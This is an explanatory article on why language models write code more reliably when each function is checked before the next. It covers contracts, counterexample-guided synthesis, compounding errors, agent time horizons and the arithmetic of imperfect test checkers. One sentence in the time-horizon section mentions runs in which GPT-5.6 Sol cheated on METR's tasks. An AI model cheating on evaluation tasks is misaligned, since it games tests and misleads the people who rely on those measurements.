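# Generating code in small checked units: how decomposition, symbolic checkers and feedback affect the correctness of programs written by language models

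## What it means to build a program in small checked steps

A large language model continues text, and since source code is text, it can write software. In the simplest method, one-pass generation, a person describes the program, the model produces all of it in a single output, and any testing comes afterwards. In the second method, a person or the model divides the program into units, usually single functions. The model writes one unit, a tool with fixed rules such as a compiler or a test runner checks it, and the model receives the results before it writes anything further. Current coding agents, which edit files and run tests many times within one request, use some version of the second method.

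### How a language model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token that might come next. Software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until the text is complete. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/τ) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/τ) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i and τ is a number called the temperature. The software almost always picks the token with the highest score when τ is near zero, and the probabilities become nearly equal as τ grows very large.

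Always picking the most likely token produces stuttering text, according to *Sampling from Large Language Models*, a set of MIT course notes (Olausson, 2025). Drawing from the full distribution also fails, because unlikely tokens are individually rare but together turn up often enough to spoil the output. A common compromise, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some chosen value.

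Because a language model samples each token, the same request can yield a different program each time, and only some of those programs work. Nothing in the sampling procedure runs the code, and the token probabilities are only loosely related to whether the program is correct, because they measure how well each token continues the text.

A model's context is everything available to it when it produces a token: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any files that software has loaded. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) treats context as a finite resource, because a model recalls details less accurately as the context fills up. The context is also the model's only information about the project, so if a function's definition isn't there, the model has to guess how the function behaves.

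A model alone can only emit tokens. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes what people now call a language model as a combination of the trained model, a set of tools, and a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request that names the tool and its arguments, such as a request to run the tests in a certain file. The harness executes the request, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. A model that works in such a loop is an agent. This matters for programming because the results of executing the code enter the context, and every later token can depend on them.

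### A program in five units

A small program for a meeting room might read one day's bookings, merge those that overlap and report when the room is free. It divides naturally into five units.

| Unit | What it may assume | What it must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Lines of text, one booking each, such as 09:00-10:30 | Pairs (start, end) in minutes after midnight, each start before its end; an error for any line that is not a booking |
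| Sort | A list of such pairs | The same pairs in order of start time |
| Merge | Pairs in order of start time | The fewest pairs, in order, that cover exactly the same minutes |
| Free slots | Merged pairs, and the room's opening hours | The fewest pairs, in order, that cover exactly the opening minutes outside all bookings |
| Format | Free slots as pairs | One line of text per slot, such as 12:00-13:00 |

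Suppose the room opens from 08:00 to 18:00 and the bookings are 13:00-14:00, 09:00-10:30, 10:00-11:15 and 11:15-12:00. Parsing gives (780, 840), (540, 630), (600, 675) and (675, 720). Sorting moves the first pair to the end. Merging leaves (540, 720) and (780, 840). The free slots are then (480, 540), (720, 780) and (840, 1080), which the report lists as 08:00-09:00, 12:00-13:00 and 14:00-18:00.

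The table's middle column lists each unit's preconditions, and the last column lists its postconditions. Together they form the unit's contract. *Introduction to Verified Functional Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a contract as a pair of guarantees. The function's environment guarantees the precondition on the input, and the function guarantees the postcondition on the output if the precondition holds. The merge unit's contract therefore guarantees nothing about the output when an input list is unsorted.

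A contract is one form of specification, a statement of what code must do that is precise enough for a tool to check. "Merge the bookings that overlap" is not precise enough, because the bookings 10:00-11:15 and 11:15-12:00 touch without overlapping, and a reader could reasonably keep them separate. The table's wording ("the fewest pairs") requires merging them. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, distinguish the user's intent, which they model as the set of all programs the user would accept, from the description in ordinary language and from the formal specification. A tool can test a program only against the formal specification. Even a good specification will usually allow some programs the user would reject, because people leave things out of their descriptions.

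Even the sort unit is hard to specify precisely. Solar-Lezama tries several specifications of sorting that turn out to be too weak. If the output only has to be in order, the input [3, 2, 4, 2, 1] may produce [5, 5, 5, 5, 5]. Requiring every output element to occur in the input still allows [3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Also requiring every input element to occur in the output still allows [1, 2, 3, 4, 4], where a second 4 has replaced a 2. Only requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input rules out all of these. For the meeting room, a sort that met only the weaker conditions could lose one of two identical bookings and duplicate another.

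### The loop

With the units and contracts in hand, the procedure is short:

```
units, contracts = plan(task)
accepted = []
for unit in units:
    code = generate(contracts[unit], accepted)
    findings = check(code, contracts[unit])
    while findings:
        if budget_spent: stop, or go back to plan
        code = repair(code, findings)    # or generate afresh
        findings = check(code, contracts[unit])
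    accepted.append(code)
program = join(accepted)
check(program, task)
```

A common first attempt at the merge unit walks along the sorted list and, whenever a booking overlaps the one before, extends the earlier booking to the end of the later one. That works on the four bookings above. But for (540, 720) and (600, 660), where the second booking lies wholly inside the first, it returns (540, 660) and loses an hour of booked time. A test that compares the minutes covered before and after will catch this. The pair of bookings is then a counterexample, a concrete input on which the code violates its specification, and the harness adds it to the context. The model can repair the code, most simply by taking the later of the two end times, or the harness can discard the attempt and sample a new one. Without the check, the fault would first appear in the finished report, as a free slot from 11:00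 to 12:00 in an occupied room.

A symbolic checker performs the check step. It is a deterministic program, such as a type checker, a test runner or a proof checker, that accepts or rejects code by fixed rules. These tools differ greatly in which errors they can catch, and acceptance by one means only that that checker found no errors.

Observer is the broader term for anything that inspects the result of one coding step and reports to the model before the next. It can be a symbolic checker, a printed trace of the program's variables as it runs, or a second language model that reads the code and comments on it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) calls it crucial that an agent gain "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as tool results or code execution. It also describes a pattern where one model call writes and another evaluates. The second model's verdict is sampled,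 though, so it may change if the evaluation is repeated.

Either ordinary code or the model can control the loop. Anthropic calls a system a workflow when code fixes the order of the steps, and an agent when the model directs its own process. In a workflow, the harness runs the merge tests whether or not the model requests them. An agent may run them, or it may write all five functions first and test at the end, which is close to one-pass generation. Anthropic describes chaining smaller model calls, with programmatic checks between them where useful, as a way to trade speed for accuracy, and advises developers to add such steps only where they demonstrably improve the results.

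### Counting successes

Because each attempt is a random draw, researchers measure code generation by success rates. The usual one is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, where "correct" means that the sample passes a set of unit tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the standard way to estimate it. Drawing just k samples per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy figure, so the experimenter draws a larger number n (200 in that work), counts the c samples that pass, and computes

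pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, so the fraction is the share of such choices that contain only failures. With ten samples of which three pass, pass@1 is 3/10. For k = 5 there are 252 possible choices, 21 of them all failures, and pass@5 comes to about 92%. The formula remains in use: *CodeForge-MA* (2026) reports its results with it.

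*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that measures like pass@k depend heavily on the quality of the tests. A pass@5 of 92% is also useful only with a checker that can identify a correct sample among the five. Lambert contrasts pass@k with the stricter pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed. Pass^k is the right measure when every attempt has to succeed. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@5 is 99.999% and its pass^5 is 59%.

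AlphaCode, an early system for programming competitions, relied on sampling and filtering programs, without repairing them. According to Olausson, it drew up to a million whole programs per task and kept those that passed the public tests. Many of these still failed the hidden tests, so AlphaCode grouped the programs it had kept by how they behaved on made-up inputs and returned one from each group.

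### Where the idea comes from

Both halves of the loop are older than language models. Dividing a program step by step was a central idea of structured programming. In *The Paradigms of Programming* (reprinted 2005), Floyd credits structured programming to Edsger Dijkstra, Niklaus Wirth, David Parnas and others. In its first phase, stepwise refinement, the programmer breaks a problem into a few simpler ones, then does the same to those.

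Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, develops a program that prints the first thousand prime numbers. His first description is a single instruction to print them. The next has two instructions, one to fill a table with primes and one to print the table. Before refining either, he defines the table as an array of integers whose k-th element is the k-th prime. He remarks that the two parts can then be developed independently. In present terms, he fixes the interface before writing the units. After writing the loop that looks for the next prime, he has to go back and rewrite the level above it, using the fact that every prime after 2 is odd, so that the loop can skip even numbers. The pseudocode allows for such revisions by returning to the plan.

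Dijkstra relied on the programmer's own reasoning to check a program. He had little faith in testing because he thought it could reveal bugs but never show that there were none. Testing every input of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers, for example, would have taken more than 10,000 years on his university's machine.

The idea of an automatic checker that gives feedback came from program synthesis, the field that searches for programs mechanically. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues had the programmer write a specification P and a "sketch" S, a partial program with holes in it. Two solvers then look for values c to fill the holes so that P(x) = S(x, c) for every input x. The first finds values that work for one random input. The second searches for an input on which the completed program and the specification give different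 results. If it finds one, the first solver must find new values that work for that input and all the earlier ones. The process ends when the second solver finds no such input, or when no values work for all the inputs collected so far, which means that the sketch itself is wrong.

A counterexample rules out every candidate program that would fail on the same input, so a few counterexamples can eliminate many candidates. For a function that counts the 1-bits in a 16-bit word, the system needed 21 rounds, although there are 65,536 possible inputs. The method got its name, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in 2008. It works best when wrong programs fail on many inputs. Solar-Lezama illustrates its known weakness with a program that must pick a constant k such that x never equals y + k. No such constant exists, but for any finite list of inputs, some constant works, so the system keeps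 finding new counterexamples that each rule out very few candidates.

A language model can take the first solver's place. *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (2023) tried this on planning tasks, using an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied) as the checker and adding its counterexamples to the prompt. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes the same arrangement with a compiler, a static analyser or a test suite as the checker. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) found that language models infer regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) substantially better when given counterexamples from a verifier.

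Replacing the 2006 system's solver with a language model made the method more widely usable but removed two guarantees. The 2006 system needed a formal specification and a half-written program, and it handled only programs with bounded inputs and a bounded number of steps. A language model can start from a request like "tell me when the room is free" and write in almost any programming language. However, the solver could propose only candidates that were right on every counterexample so far, and its search had to end because at worst it would run through all the inputs. A language model has the counterexamples in its context, but it may still write code that fails on one of them again or breaks a case that worked earlier. A loop built around a language model therefore has to rerun the old tests in every round, and it needs a limit on how long it runs.

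In *The New Compiler Stack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast between traditional compilers, which are deterministic, and language models, whose changes to code need a separate validation step. Reading the code is a poor substitute for validation because the mistakes tend to look reasonable. Councilman and colleagues asked models for scripts to install the Python package numpy on different Linux systems. Many of the scripts always used the installer pip, which is a sensible choice on Red Hat's system but does not work for a system-wide installation on Debian.

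## Why a long program is hard to generate in one pass

Long programs are harder to write than short ones for at least three reasons. A longer program has more places to go wrong. Text about one part of a task can interfere with how the model writes another. An early mistake also stays in the context, and later code builds on it. These causes usually occur together, so a falling success rate isn't enough to identify which one is responsible. But they have different remedies. Checking each unit helps against accumulating errors, while giving each unit its own context helps only if the parts interfere with each other.

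### Errors multiply

Suppose a program requires n decisions and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole program is then right with probability p^n. For p = 0.99 and n = 100 this is about 0.37, and for n = 500 it is below 0.01. Solving p^n = s for n gives the number of decisions at which success falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

If each decision has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct drops to one half after 69 decisions. At 99.9%, this takes 693 decisions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps but makes the feasible tasks ten times as long.

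A decision here means a point where the program could really go wrong, and most tokens are not decisions. Tokens such as a closing bracket or the rest of a variable name are almost fully determined by the code before them, so a long function may contain only a few dozen decisions. In the merge unit of the meeting-room program, two of these decisions are how to handle bookings that touch and how to handle a booking that lies inside another.

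The formula is most useful as a baseline. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that must make four independent repairs and succeeds at each with probability 80%. The formula predicts that it will complete all four 0.8^4 = 41% of the time. If it does, the compounding of failures at individual steps is enough to explain the result. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something else is also lowering its success rate. Peng and colleagues define the horizon residual as the logarithm of predicted over actual success, here ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. The prediction has to use the success rates of the actual steps, because longer tasks often contain harder steps as well as more of them.

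### Parts of a task interfere with each other

Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model solves two problems less well in one context than in two. Their measure is generation complexity, the expected number of samples needed to get one correct solution:

N(x) = 1 / (total probability of all correct solutions to x).

N(x) is the average number of samples a model needs to solve a problem x, so a model that solves x in 5% of its attempts has N(x) = 20. If x combines two problems, x1 and x2, the model needs N(x) samples on average to solve both in one context. If it works on them in separate contexts, it needs N(x1)·N(x2) pairs of samples on average before both solutions in a pair are right. If N(x) equals N(x1)·N(x2), the problems don't interfere with each other.

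Their theory starts from the scores that the model computes for each possible next token. While the model writes the code for x2, the presence of x1 adds noise to these scores. Let X be the noise on the wrong tokens, averaged with their probabilities as weights, minus the noise on the right token. Wolf and colleagues assume that X is a continuous random variable, symmetric around zero, that never exceeds some bound M in size. If the right token had probability p without the noise, its new probability is at most

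p / (p + (1 − p)·e^X).

Noise that averages to zero still does harm. For a token with p = 0.9, X = −2 raises the probability only to 0.985, while X = +2 lowers it to 0.549. The probability of a program is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one helpful and one harmful disturbance together give 0.985 × 0.549 = 0.54, compared with 0.81 for two undisturbed tokens. On a logarithmic scale, this is a loss of 0.2 per token. Wolf and colleagues write Δ for the average loss at the edge of the range of confidence they consider, and also estimate it at about 0.2 for tokens with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9.

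Over a long program the gains and losses average out, and the total loss is very likely to reach at least a quarter of its expected value. This leads to the main theorem,

N(x) ≥ N(x1) · N(x2) · exp(Δ(L1 + L2)/4),

where L1 and L2 are the lengths in tokens of the shortest correct solutions.

Success falls exponentially with the number of parts even when each part has its own context. For example, if ten parts each succeed half the time, all ten succeed together about once in a thousand attempts. The theorem bounds the loss that remains after dividing out this effect. For a task with two steps, the logarithm of N(x) / (N(x1)·N(x2)) is the horizon residual.

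To measure the ratio, Wolf and colleagues joined pairs of problems from two collections. HumanEval contains short Python functions, and a combined problem required writing two of them and, in one version, returning the product of their outputs. Code Contests contains harder competition problems, and the combined program had to read both inputs and print both answers. They used only problems that the model, Llama 3 8B, could solve alone at least 10% of the time, built 50 pairs for each experiment and drew 200 samples per problem. Most HumanEval pairs took about twice as many samples in one context as the separate success rates predicted, and some took up to 10 times as many. Most Code Contests pairs took at least 5 times as many, and some took 20 times as many. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

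The larger Llama 3 70B did much better on the same Code Contests pairs. Wolf and colleagues then put four problems into its prompt and asked for a program that solved only two of them. In most cases, the model now needed at least five times the predicted number of samples. The amount of code to write had not changed, so the irrelevant text must have made the task harder.

These ratios are rough. Combined problems succeeded about once in 200 attempts, so 200 samples would produce one success on average, but often none or three by chance. The combined program also has to read and print two sets of data in the right order, which neither problem requires alone. And the paired problems are unrelated, unlike the units of a real program. Seeing the merge function, for example, should help a model write the free-slots function, because it shows how the program represents a booking.

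The claim about exponential growth is weaker still. To test it, Wolf and colleagues took correct solutions from the datasets and computed the probability the model assigned to each, with and without the other problem in the context. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities grew by about 0.05 per token. They take this slope as an estimate of Δ/4 and say that it matches the sampled ratios. But Code Contests solutions are a few hundred tokens long, and at 300 tokens a slope of 0.05 implies a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million. At that slope, the sampled factors of 5 to 20 would fit programs of only 32 to 60 tokens.

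The two measurements disagree because the slope describes how much less likely one particular text becomes, whereas generation complexity depends on the total probability of all correct programs. If the second problem leads the model to call a variable "total" instead of "s", the dataset's solution becomes far less likely while the chance of a correct program stays the same. Wolf and colleagues chose the datasets' solutions so as not to favour either condition, and they concede that this test is less reliable than sampling. The test shows that the extra context shifts the model's probabilities and that the shifts add up over a long text, but it doesn't show how often the model fails.

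The theorem covers all correct solutions at once only if there are few of them. The condition is L1 + L2 > c·ln(S/δ), where S is the number of correct solutions, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and c is about 200 by the paper's own estimates. For a program of 1,600 tokens and δ = 10%, S can be at most about 300, but ten free choices between two variable names already give 1,024 correct programs. At 300 tokens, the condition fails even for a single correct solution unless δ is raised to about 22%. With these constants, the exponential bound is of little use for ordinary programs, and the sampled ratios are a better guide to the size of the effect.

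The Llama 3 models also wrote their code without the long written reasoning that current models produce before they answer. Two experiments from autumn 2026 found interference in models that do produce such reasoning, although neither used programming tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave models a chain of small calculations in which every step uses the result of the one before. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task was extended to 96 steps. In a further experiment on Qwen3-8B, Zhao found that most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens, and that the request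 for more steps contributed little.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and then put several of them into one prompt. With ten difficult science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. They attribute the drop to shorter reasoning rather than noise. In the open models whose reasoning they could measure, the reasoning per question shrank roughly as k^(−0.54) when the prompt held k questions, so with ten questions each got about 29% of its usual amount. Accuracy fell on questions that needed a lot of reasoning but held up on those that needed little, even though most responses used less than a quarter of the available context. If the same is true of code, asking for one difficult function and nine easy ones in the same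 prompt would reduce accuracy most on the difficult one.

### Early errors stay in the text

When a model writes a program in one pass, it can't change a token it has already written. Suppose the parse function returns each booking as a start and a duration, although the original contract specifies a start and an end. Every later function that uses the bookings then has to treat the second value as a duration, and a merge function that follows the original contract will be wrong in this program.

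Mistakes may also lead to more mistakes, because the most natural continuation of a text that contains errors may be one with further errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

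The accuracy of single turns fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. To test whether the growing context alone caused this decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and found that larger models were no less prone to it.

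With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting the old turns helped models that don't reason, but instructing them to verify each answer didn't fully solve the problem. So self-conditioning may well no longer affect current models, at least on simple tasks.

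Even with recent models, the correctness of later code still depends on earlier code. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) collected 100 chains of real bug fixes from 54 Python projects. The bugs in each chain affect overlapping code. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the bugs in order. They fixed 58.9% of bugs on average when the repository contained the human developers' correct fixes for all earlier bugs, but only 36.5% when it contained the models' own earlier patches. The models received only the next bug report each time, so they weren't told when an earlier patch had failed its tests.

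The later bugs were not harder in themselves. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of the first bugs in a chain, 70% of the second and 76% of the third. When it worked on top of its own patches, it fixed 62%, 40% and 28%. Across the models, 48% of the failures on second and third bugs were on bugs that the same system had fixed when it started from correct code. In the cases that Jin and colleagues could trace to a shared file, the earlier patch had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. The agent began each bug in these runs with a fresh conversation. Keeping the old conversation raised the average only to 36.9%, which suggests that the problem was in the code itself.

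### Why p^n is often too pessimistic

On a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that models which write token by token can't stay correct for long because their errors compound. The argument assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that none is ever corrected. Both assumptions are wrong for current models. Sinha and colleagues use the same assumptions in their formula but say plainly that they are simplifications.

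Errors cluster in the harder tasks. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and has 98% accuracy per step on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, so p^n predicts that 37% of the tasks will succeed. The actual success rate is 57%, because all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones succeed. Using the average error rate therefore underestimates how often long tasks succeed when the errors are concentrated in some of them.

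A reasoning model can also find and correct mistakes in a draft before giving its answer. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. Its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176, which works out at one uncorrected error in about 10,000 steps.

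This objection refutes the claim that long outputs are hopeless, but length still matters because even an effective error rate of one in 10,000 compounds with length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three types of curve on 10,664 agent runs. Geometric decline, in which success falls as p^n, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff curve, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length and then failing.

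### How long a task coding agents can complete

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and fits a curve of a model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length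 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR's older collection had few tasks of that length. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

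The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI systems, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Long tasks also differ from short ones in content. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which tests coding over several rounds, reports that scores fall as tasks get longer but warns against attributing this to length alone.

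An agent is also far from reliable on tasks at its 50% horizon. Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time, which is the continuous form of p^n and gives each agent a half-life. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 13 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The runs that last longest come mostly from the easy tasks, so the overall failure rate falls with time.

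METR's figures also depend on the kind of task. The November update included work that calls for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The week-long horizon applies to tasks whose results a program can check, and the agents that reach it test their code as they go, so the figure already includes whatever they gain from checking.

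## What checking each unit does to the odds of success

The expected work of producing a correct program grows exponentially with the number of units if a checker tests only the finished program, but only linearly if it tests each unit before the model writes the next.

### One check at the end, or one after each unit

Suppose a program has n units, the model writes each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker never makes a mistake. If the checker sees only the whole program and reports only pass or fail, every failure forces the model to write all n units again. A full attempt succeeds with probability p^n, so the model needs 1/p^n attempts on average, and each costs n unit generations:

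expected work with one check at the end = n / p^n.

If the checker tests each unit as soon as it exists, a failure costs only that unit. Each unit then takes 1/p attempts on average:

expected work with a check after each unit = n / p.

For p = 0.8 and n = 20, the first formula gives about 1,735 unit generations and the second gives 25. With the same p, the five units of the meeting-room program would take about 15 generations by the first formula and about 6 by the second.

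Between these extremes, the checker can test the units in groups of m. Each of the n/m groups requires generating m/p^m units on average, so the whole program requires n/p^m.

| Units written between checks | Expected unit generations for n = 20, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 5 | 61 |
| 10 | 186 |
| 20 | 1,735 |

The exponent depends on the number of units between checks, not on the size of the program, so a program ten times as long takes ten times as much work if the checks stay equally frequent. Checking every second unit is nearly as good as checking every one, at least at this value of p.

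Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) proved the same result for single tokens in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. Their model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and has to produce a string of D zeros. On average, this takes D·2^D model calls if the checker runs only on complete strings, and 2D if a perfect checker runs after each token. For D = 20, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

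A strong model gains much less on a short program. At p = 0.99, a program of 20 units takes about 24 generations with one check at the end and 20 with a check after each unit. A program of 500 units takes about 76,000 and 505. The gain depends on n(1 − p), the expected number of wrong units in a first draft. If this number is well below one, the first draft is usually right and checking each unit saves little work.

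The formula for the single check is also harsher than normal practice. A test runner usually reports which tests failed, so the model can keep most of the program and repair the rest. The saving comes from keeping correct work and finding errors before other code depends on them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes that agents in general make mistakes no more often on long tasks than on short ones, but rarely catch and reverse an early mistake.

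### When the checker makes mistakes

Let α be the false acceptance rate, the probability that the checker passes a wrong unit, and let β be the false rejection rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. An attempt then yields a right unit that passes with probability p(1 − β), and a wrong unit that passes with probability (1 − p)α. By Bayes' rule, an accepted unit is right with probability

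r = p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α),

and a program of n accepted units is right with probability r^n.

With p = 0.8, n = 20 and β = 0 again, a checker that passes one wrong unit in ten (α = 0.1) gives r = 97.6%, but the whole program is right only 61% of the time. If the checker passes one wrong unit in a hundred (α = 0.01), r is 99.75% and the program is right 95% of the time.

Aksu (2026) points out in *Odds Law* that the formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a unit is right before the check are p/(1 − p), here 4 to 1. Passing the check multiplies these odds by (1 − β)/α, so they become 40 to 1 for α = 0.1 and 400 to 1 for α = 0.01.

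These odds can help a developer decide whether to improve the model or the tests. Suppose α is 0.1. Switching to a model that makes half as many errors raises p from 0.8 to 0.9, which multiplies each unit's odds of being right by 2.25 and raises the program's chance of being right from 61% to 80%. Keeping the original model and writing tests that cut α to 0.01 multiplies each unit's odds by ten and raises the program's chance to 95%. Better tests can also take little effort, because a model can write them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding generated tests reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11% on average. With the original model and the same number of units, this would raise the program's chance from 66% to 90%.

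The checker also has to get better as the program grows. With 200 units instead of 20, α = 0.01 gives 61% again, and returning to 95% requires α = 0.001. A test suite that is good enough for a small program may be far too weak for a large one made of the same kind of code.

False rejections mainly slow the process down. If the checker rejects half of all correct units (β = 0.5) and α is 0.01, the expected work doubles from 25 to 50 generations, while the program's chance of being right falls only from 95% to about 90%. This holds only if the model can keep trying. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a coding agent with a second language model that accepted or rejected its patches. With a single attempt per bug, submitting only accepted patches lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the second model rejected some correct patches and the agent could not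 try again.

The same imperfect checker gives much worse results if it runs only at the end. Just 1.2% of complete 20-unit programs are correct, so even if the checker accepts only a small share of the wrong ones, they can make up much of what it accepts. An accepted program would be correct 10% of the time at α = 0.1 and 54% of the time at α = 0.01. This comparison somewhat understates how well a final check works, since a typical wrong program contains several faulty units and is easier to catch than a single faulty unit. But it shows why filtering many bad candidates through a mediocre test suite works poorly.

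### The limits of resampling

It may seem that a model could make up for a weak checker by trying more often. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a procedure that draws N samples and submits a random one of those that pass. It is right with probability

r · (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where s = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α is the probability that a sample passes. More samples bring the second factor closer to 1, but r doesn't change. For a hard unit with p = 0.05, α = 0.1 and β = 0, r is 34%. About two thirds of the accepted versions are wrong, no matter how many the model writes.

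Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first set out this limit for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and a similar collection, MBPP, with each collection's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine whether solutions were correct. For each model, they estimated how often a solution that passed the original tests was correct, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts. Weaker models had lower limits, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples.

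They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. A correct solution earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and no solution earned 0. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they report, even though extra attempts lost no points. This is because the model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. For some weak models, the best limit was zero attempts.

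Iyengar's later measurements show that α depends on the model as well as on the tests. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small, weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of wrong programs among those that pass, which also depends on p. If, for illustration, the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong and about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but they are harder to detect, so a developer who moves to a better model can't assume that α stays the same and may lose part of the expected gain.

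These results concern sampling from scratch. A model that receives the failed test can do better than one that tries again without it, but it can't repair a fault that no test detects.

### MAKER: voting instead of checking

When steps have no checker, a system can use a vote among repeated samples instead, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, divides a task into single steps and handles each with fresh model calls, given only the information needed for that step. It keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other, then carries that answer into the next step.

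Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The vote is a race between two candidates, and a lead of k votes makes the odds (p/(1 − p))^k that the winner is right. For a task of s steps, the probability that every step is right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

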